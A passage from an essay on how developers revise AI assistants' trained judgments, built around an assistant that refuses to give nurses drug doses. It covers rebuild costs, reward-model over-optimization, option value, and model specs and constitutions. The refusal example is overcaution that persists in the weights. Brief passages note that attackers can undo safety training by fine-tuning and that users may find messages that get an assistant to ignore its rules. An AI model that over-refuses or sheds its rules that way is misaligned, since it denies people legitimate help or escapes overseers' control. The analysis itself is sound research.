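The twelfth version comes a little closer to a change of standard. It used far more emoji than earlier versions. In a week-long test, the measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%, while the measure of how many people used them hardly changed. The team then changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and the next three versions used fewer emoji. The team had also optimized the twelfth version too hard against its reward model. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers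 higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. It made so many changes at once that it is impossible to tell how much restarting contributed to the recovery, if the team restarted at all.

Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, which seems too generous. People corrected the faults they were measuring. A tendency to refuse nurses could last through all 15 versions if nobody tested for it, whether or not each version began with fresh weights.

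A developer who restarts from the base model also still needs current data. In one experiment, the team trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from earlier versions. People used the characters 10.6% more with the first copy than with the second. This result concerns engagement, and a developer with other aims might find a smaller benefit. A developer can rebuild from an old base model and still use the latest assistant to find out which questions need attention.

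### When resetting does more harm than good

Some research on plasticity gives a reason to be wary of resets. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) pretrained a GPT-style language model with 0.1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, then continued training it on a mixture of that text and a larger collection of web pages. They compared continuing from the existing weights with a *full reset*, which erased everything the model had learned in the first stage.

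The full reset did worse than continuing from the existing weights. The gap narrowed when the first stage was longer, because the extra training on the first dataset had left those weights in a worse state. Even then, the benefit of a fresh start didn't make up for the lost knowledge.

Their own method changes the weights while staying as close to the old ones as possible. For each weight matrix $W$, it looks for the nearest matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

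$$\min_{\widetilde W}\;\|W-\widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^{\top}\widetilde W = I, \qquad\text{with solution}\quad \widetilde W = W\,(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}.$$

The first expression is the sum of squared changes to the weights. The solution keeps the matrix's learned directions but makes the matrix stretch all of them equally. Networks with this property tend to learn more easily, and Han and colleagues prove that the property limits some known symptoms of lost plasticity, such as inactive units. A short calculation approximates the solution and adds less than 1% to training time. In the language test, FIRE performed better than both the full reset and continued training.

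In some Atari games, where repeated training on the same experience had badly damaged plasticity, a full reset did about as well as FIRE. But in image recognition, each full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy that the network had to recover from. A full reset seems worthwhile when the old learning is of little use or the damage to plasticity is severe.

The full reset in this study is far more drastic than rebuilding an assistant, which keeps everything from pretraining and discards only what came afterwards. The results therefore don't show that rebuilding is wasteful. They also concern skills in a very small model, and the researchers leave fine-tuning to future work. FIRE aims to preserve what a network has learned, and it doesn't distinguish an outdated refusal from useful knowledge. A developer might use it to make last year's assistant learn faster, but would still have to teach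 the assistant the new verdict.

Model size matters for all this evidence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that training on feedback made small models worse at general language tasks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters kept or improved their performance. The researchers warned that conclusions drawn only from small models could be wrong for larger ones. That warning applies to FIRE, which used a model with 100 million parameters, and to the study of iterated RLHF, which used one with 410 million.

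### Starting points for code

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared base models and assistants as starting points. They used five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each available in base and instruction-tuned versions. They first trained all of them to reproduce good code, then applied either DPO or BoNBoN, a method that trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. For correctness, each preference pair consisted of a program that passed its tests and one that failed.

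On average, training improved the base versions' correctness scores by 28.8% and the instruction-tuned versions' by 4.9%. These are relative gains, so small improvements look large for models that start with low scores. CodeLlama-7B's base version went from 0.8% to 1.0% on an efficiency test, which counts as a 25% gain.

The table gives some of the final scores, as the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt before and after training with DPO.

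| Model and test | From the base version | From the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 46.3 → 43.9 | 72.0 → 73.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MBPP | 63.0 → 69.0 | 64.6 → 63.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP | 55.6 → 60.8 | 54.8 → 53.7 |

Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that starting from the instruction-tuned version usually gives better results. The last two rows are exceptions, where the base version did better. The difference was much larger when another language model rated code quality on a ten-point scale. After DPO, the Llama model scored 6.53 when it started from the instruction-tuned version and 0.03 when it started from the base version.

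A score of 0.03 suggests the model had not learned to respond to instructions at all. The version trained from the base model had received only the coding data, while the other had already been through Meta's full post-training. A developer rebuilding its own assistant would repeat that post-training. The experiment therefore more closely resembles rebuilding from the base model after losing most of the old data.

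It also shows a risk of stacking. The instruction-tuned Llama model got worse at HumanEval in the first stage and worse again with DPO. Across the study, models that lost ground in the first stage fully recovered only a quarter of the time. All these results concern coding skill and code quality. The instruction-tuned versions' smaller gains are weak evidence of lock-in, because nobody had taught the models one standard for good code and then replaced it with another, and because those versions had less room to improve.

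### What a rebuild costs

Rebuilding repeats post-training but not pretraining. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 1.7 million GPU hours. Touvron and colleagues then ran PPO for 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each). If they used 1,000 GPUs, the longest run would have taken about 2% as many GPU hours as pretraining. This estimate excludes rejection sampling and the reward models, and a developer that also trains its assistant at length on mathematics or programming has much more to repeat.

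Rebuilding from the base model takes more compute as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer produces 15 versions, each round adds the same amount of new data, and each rebuild uses all the data so far. The developer then processes 120 rounds' worth of data in total, compared with 15 if it trains each version on top of the last using only the new data. If it trains on top of the last version but also reuses all the old data each time, it still processes 120, and each round trains the model again on old verdicts that have already shaped it.

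A rebuild may not be worthwhile for a single verdict. In the earlier calculation without a penalty, starting from the base model saves 65.8 units of training on the nurse verdict with reinforcement learning, or 5 with supervised fine-tuning, but the developer has to teach everything else again. One rebuild can cover all the verdicts that have changed since the last rebuild, so rebuilding becomes more worthwhile as revisions accumulate. It also removes the residue that Huang and colleagues found after a reversal, as long as no data from the old assistant reintroduce it.

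Small repairs are easily lost when a developer rebuilds from the base model. Nie and colleagues use DPO as a quick patch for urgent safety and style problems. Suppose a developer applies such a patch to stop the assistant confusing milligrams with micrograms. If the developer adds the patch's training examples to the main dataset, the next rebuilt assistant will probably avoid the mistake too. If an engineer adjusted the previous assistant's weights and kept no examples, the mistake will return.

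The developer therefore needs to keep both the data and a test for every repair. It should also expect some new faults, because different data and a different run can change behaviour unintentionally. Meta had its annotators compare answers from the new and previous versions of Llama 2-Chat during the next round, partly to catch such regressions. If the two versions answer questions about nurses differently, the comparison also gives raters the mixed pairs that a single assistant with a fixed habit rarely produces.

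Users may notice the change more than the developer does. A hospital whose procedures assume the assistant refuses to give doses could find that the next version gives them 98.3% of the time. Training on top of the last assistant doesn't guarantee a gentler change, since training on a strong second verdict can also reverse the behaviour in one round. The developer could try the new version on a small share of users first. Nie and colleagues typically gave a new model to 10% of users for a week and compared it with the current one, though a week of usage figures wouldn't show whether the answers to nurses were appropriate.

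None of these studies ran the nurse example's two-by-two comparison on a real model. Doing so with a small model would take fairly few resources. Researchers could teach an early verdict, reverse it, and train four assistants that differ only in their starting weights and in whether the old labels had been revised. They should measure old skills as well as the disputed behaviour, because an assistant could give the right verdict on nurses but have forgotten how to calculate a dose.

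Until someone does this, a sensible compromise is to train small, urgent repairs into the current assistant and rebuild from the base model at planned intervals. Before each rebuild, the developer should review the repairs and drop any that express a judgment it no longer holds. Otherwise last year's hurried repair for the nurse's request becomes part of the standard dataset, and every later assistant learns it from the start.

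## When to train on an unsettled judgment and when to wait

The developer would have fewer old verdicts to remove later if it trained on fewer of them while the overseer was still unsure. But nurses are asking about doses today, and the assistant will respond somehow even if she hasn't decided. She has to choose what it does in the meantime, and her choice affects how hard it will be to act on her eventual decision.

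### Four ways to act before deciding

She can *train on her best guess*. If β is small, the assistant will then refuse almost every time. If she changes her mind, the developer has to revise the labels and then retrain or rebuild.

The developer can *leave the case out*, so that no example about nurses goes into training, and store the votes for later. Until then, the assistant's behaviour towards nurses depends on pretraining and on examples about other people, so training it to refuse similar requests from them can still make it refuse nurses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related point about vague rules. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what the model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

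In DPO, recording a tie as a soft label of 0.5 pulls the assistant back towards the reference model's odds, while leaving the pair out does not. An overseer who wants the assistant to stay close to the reference model on this question should therefore record the tie.

She can *train the model to treat the question as open*. OpenAI does this for political questions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an example from the October 2026 version. A user who has said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The approved answer gives the views of both supporters and critics, while the rejected one takes the side the user would probably like. For the nurse, the equivalent is the hedged response that gives the range from the leaflet.

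A hedged response is also a trained behaviour, and it could be harder to remove than a refusal. Suppose the base model gives all three responses equally often, and 80 of 100 raters prefer the hedged one to each of the others. Training with β = 0.1 then makes the hedged response about a million times as likely as a plain dose, so reinforcement learning would almost never sample a plain dose to reward. Supervised fine-tuning would need about 16 units of training to reach 60% plain doses, compared with 5.9 when starting from the assistant that refuses. With β = 0.5, the assistant would hedge 89% of the time and give each of the other two responses about 6% of the time, so its behaviour would be much easier to revise.

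Finally, she can *put the current rule in the system prompt*, the instructions that the model reads at the start of every conversation. The rule might tell the model not to give doses to people whose profession it can't check. The developer can change this text in minutes, but the model may not always follow it, and every product that needs the rule has to include it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term *option value* for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has option value if the overseer may learn something that changes her decision and acting now would be hard to undo.

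This invented calculation measures harm and training effort in the same points. Treating every nurse wrongly for a year does 20 points of harm, so an assistant that is wrong half the time does 10. The overseer leans towards refusing, but thinks there is a probability $q$ that by the end of the year she will have good reason to favour answering. Undoing a trained refusal and teaching the opposite would take 30 points of effort. Every option involves teaching a verdict once, so that effort drops out of the comparison.

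Training on the refusal now loses no further points if she keeps her view and 20 + 30 = 50 points if she changes it, so the expected loss is $50q$, where $q$ is the probability that she changes it. Leaving the case out loses 10 points either way, because the assistant refuses half the time. So she should train now if $q$ is below 20% and leave the case out if it is higher.

More generally, let $g$ be the harm that training prevents if the verdict is right, $b$ the harm it adds if the verdict is wrong, and $R$ the cost of reversal, with $g$ and $b$ measured against leaving the case out. Training now is better when

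$$(1-q)\,g > q\,(b+R), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{g}{g+b+R}.$$

In the example, $g$ and $b$ are both 10 and $R$ is 30. If reversal carried no penalty, the threshold would be 50%, and she could follow her best guess. Lock-in lowers the threshold to 20%.

The other two options can beat both of these. Suppose the hedged response loses 6 points whichever verdict is right, and training it away once she decides loses 3 more. Suppose the assistant follows a written rule 90% of the time and gives the dose otherwise, and maintaining the rule loses 3 points. The expected loss from the written rule is then $2(1-q) + 18q + 3$, or $5 + 16q$.

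| Chance that she changes her mind | Train on the refusal | Leave the case out | Train the hedged response | Write the rule in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 9 | 11.4 |

Training on the refusal loses the fewest points when $q$ is below about 15%, the written rule loses the fewest between 15% and 25%, and the hedged response loses the fewest above that. If removing the hedged response lost more than 4 points, leaving the case out would be better than training the hedged response. The developer could also avoid the loss from removal by asking for the hedged response in the instructions.

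The overseer should estimate $q$, the chance that she will change her own verdict, from the share of her past provisional verdicts that she reversed within a year. She shouldn't use the raters' split, because a vote of 60 to 40 only shows how much raters disagree today. The machine learning experts in Amershi's study changed about 18% of their labels in four weeks, which would put them in the range where a written rule is the best choice, though some of those changes were probably slips.

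Waiting also needs a plan. If nobody studies the question, the overseer will probably be just as undecided next year, and the developer will have accepted a year of poor answers for nothing. She could set a date to decide and use the time to find out, for example, how often people lie about being nurses.

Reversing a judgment takes little extra work if the developer already plans to rebuild from the base model next year, because one more changed verdict adds little except relabelling. If the loss from reversal is 2 points, training on the refusal has an expected loss of 8.8 at $q$ = 40%, slightly less than any alternative. So a developer that rebuilds regularly can reasonably train on judgments it is less sure of.

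### Which rules change when the text changes

AI companies have written down many of their rules and describe some as revisable. But editing a rule changes a deployed assistant's behavior only if the assistant reads the rule when it runs.

*Rule-based rewards*, a method OpenAI published in 2024, use the rules during training. A language model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, such as that a refusal is judgmental, and a simple formula turns the results into a reward. As with other rubrics, the developer can edit a statement and rescore the answers with little compute, but the deployed assistant stays the same until the developer retrains it.

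*Deliberative alignment*, another OpenAI method from 2024, is easier to mistake for a method in which the model reads the policy as it answers. A model first writes its reasoning and answers with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy. Next, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can see the policy. When the finished assistant reasons about a rule on nurses before answering, it is recalling last year's wording, and editing the policy file won't change that.

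The Model Spec is a target for training. OpenAI describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and names revisability as one of the Spec's three success criteria. It has revised the Spec often since the first version in 2024. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people, who largely agreed with the Spec, and then changed some of the text (*Collective alignment*, 2025). In August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that predate its reasoning models (*Model Release Notes*). In October it reorganized the document around five values and removed most of the detailed advice on style.

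The models take longer to change. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and warns that training may lag behind updates. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that when the October version came out, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect it and said it was exploring new training methods. Models under the same Spec can also change at different times. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists an update from the same day that made GPT-6 less flattering for free users but left the main version for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged.

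A model's trained behaviour can also lead a developer to change the written rules. OpenAI says that when training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec until they match. Changing the Spec may be right if the behaviour turns out to be better than the rule. But if an assistant has learned to refuse nurses, rewriting the rule to allow the refusals is much less work than retraining, so a busy developer could turn an earlier tentative judgment into official policy.

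OpenAI also publishes tests for compliance with the Spec. Newer models do better on them, which the company attributes mostly to real improvement and slightly to scoring older models against more recent policies. Researchers studying lock-in would benefit from measuring that second effect separately, which they could do by scoring each model against both the Spec in force when it was trained and the current one. The difference would show how far the model lags behind the current Spec, but not how hard it would be to retrain.

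Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the constitution as reflecting the company's current thinking but written to change over time.

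There is unusually direct evidence that this text reaches the weights. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The published constitution has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as that model's system prompt. Anthropic could change the prompt in an afternoon, but a new version of the constitution affects Claude only through further training or if someone puts the text in the prompt.

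| Text | When it is used | What an edit changes immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Scoring answers during training | The next training run |
| Policies in deliberative alignment | Writing and judging training examples | The next training run |
| Model Spec | Setting targets for training and tests | The target |
| Claude's constitution | Writing, revising and ranking training answers | The next training run |
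| System prompt | Every conversation | The assistant's next answer |

Anthropic explains its reasons in the constitution because models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour to use good judgment in new situations, a spokesperson told Fortune. Learning the reasons might make some revisions easier. If the assistant refuses to tell nurses a dose because it has learned that strangers could misuse it, a line in the prompt saying that the dose is printed in every box might change its answer. But the assistant may also apply that reason to carers and pharmacy students, so if the overseer later rejects the reason, she may have more behaviour to correct. None of these documents reports a test of either effect.

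### The case for firm training

Making a model easy to revise also makes mistaken or harmful changes easier. An attacker, or an engineer who picked the wrong dataset, can undo safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning. If the judgments are written as rules instead, a user may find a message that gets the assistant to ignore them. The overseer can also make a bad revision herself.

The value of firm training depends on the verdict. Suppose firm training makes a justified revision harder, a loss of 30 points, but prevents an unjustified one. The verdict on the nurse's request has a 40% chance of a justified revision and a 5% chance of an unjustified one, which would do 20 points of harm. On average, firm training would lead to a loss of 12 points and prevent a loss of 1. For a request to help make a nerve agent, the chance of a justified revision might be 1%, and an unjustified one,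 still at 5%, might do 2,000 points of harm. Firm training would then lead to an average loss of 0.3 points and prevent a loss of 100.

The overseer should also train on some judgments that she seriously doubts. Suppose the nurse asks about a drug so dangerous that wrongly answering everyone would lose 200 points instead of 20, with the other numbers unchanged. Even with a 40% chance that the overseer will reverse the refusal, training on it has an expected loss of 20 points, compared with 22.2 for a written rule. Leaving the case out has an expected loss of 64, because half the answers would still give the dose.

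OpenAI's Model Spec has a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Anthropic's constitution also contains hard constraints that users can't override, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. Each company can still change its own hard rules and train a new model.

People may also want protection from their own later decisions. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse. Under the October Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same authority. If the user asks for a lava cake, the assistant checks first, but if they say to order it despite the earlier instruction, the assistant should order it. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making the earlier rule inconvenient to undo. An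 overseer could want the same for verdicts she reached carefully. For example, she could require two people to approve a change and a week to pass before it takes effect. That would slow hasty revisions without making the model itself harder to retrain.

### Easy for the overseer, hard for everyone else

Supporters of editable rules can reply that a model needn't be equally easy to revise on every topic or for every person. The nurse verdict should be easy for the overseer to change and hard for a user to change by insisting. The refusal to help with a nerve agent should be hard for almost anyone to change. This goal is sensible, but current training methods can only partly achieve it.

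Developers can vary firmness by topic, using more training examples for a settled verdict or a larger β for an unsettled one. Varying the wording of refusals may also help. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that had learned varied refusals kept them longer than models that had learned stock sentences, so a developer could teach settled refusals in many wordings and provisional ones in one stock sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way to control how easily a verdict can be revised, and the two kinds of refusal would still share weights. Even unrelated preference training weakened refusals in experiments by Lu and colleagues, so retraining the assistant to answer nurses could easily weaken other refusals too.

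A training example has the same effect no matter who supplies it, so one that rewards giving the dose works equally well for the overseer and for someone who has stolen the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, who can retrain it depends on ordinary security. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can retrain it.

Written instructions work better here, because developers can train a model to treat them differently depending on who wrote them. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI can change a rule's level as well as its wording. Mowshowitz notes with regret that the October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can explicitly override.

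The same revision covers a model that expects its overseer to change her mind. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model can help people reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This also applies to OpenAI's own instructions. An assistant that predicts the overseer will eventually favor answering nurses should keep following the current rule, and can tell her it disagrees.

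For the nurse's request, this suggests training the model firmly to follow written rules and respect their order of authority, while keeping the disputed rule in the text. The approach depends on how reliably the model follows rules that conflict with its other training. A developer can check this by running the same 1,000 requests under a rule to refuse, a rule to answer and no rule. If the model refuses 95% of the time under the first rule and 5% under the second, the overseer can revise the verdict by editing the rule. If it still refuses 60% of the time under the second, much of the old verdict is in the weights and she needs to retrain the model. The developer should then repeat the test with users who claim to be doctors or who tell the model that the rule has changed.

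The developer should also repeat the test after every round of training, because training can build a written rule into the weights. If the developer saves conversations in which the assistant followed the rule, removes the system prompt and trains the next assistant on the answers, that assistant learns to refuse nurses even without the rule in its prompt. To keep the rule editable, the developer has to record which rules were in force in each conversation, and either leave the affected answers out of the training data or keep the rule in the prompt when training on them.
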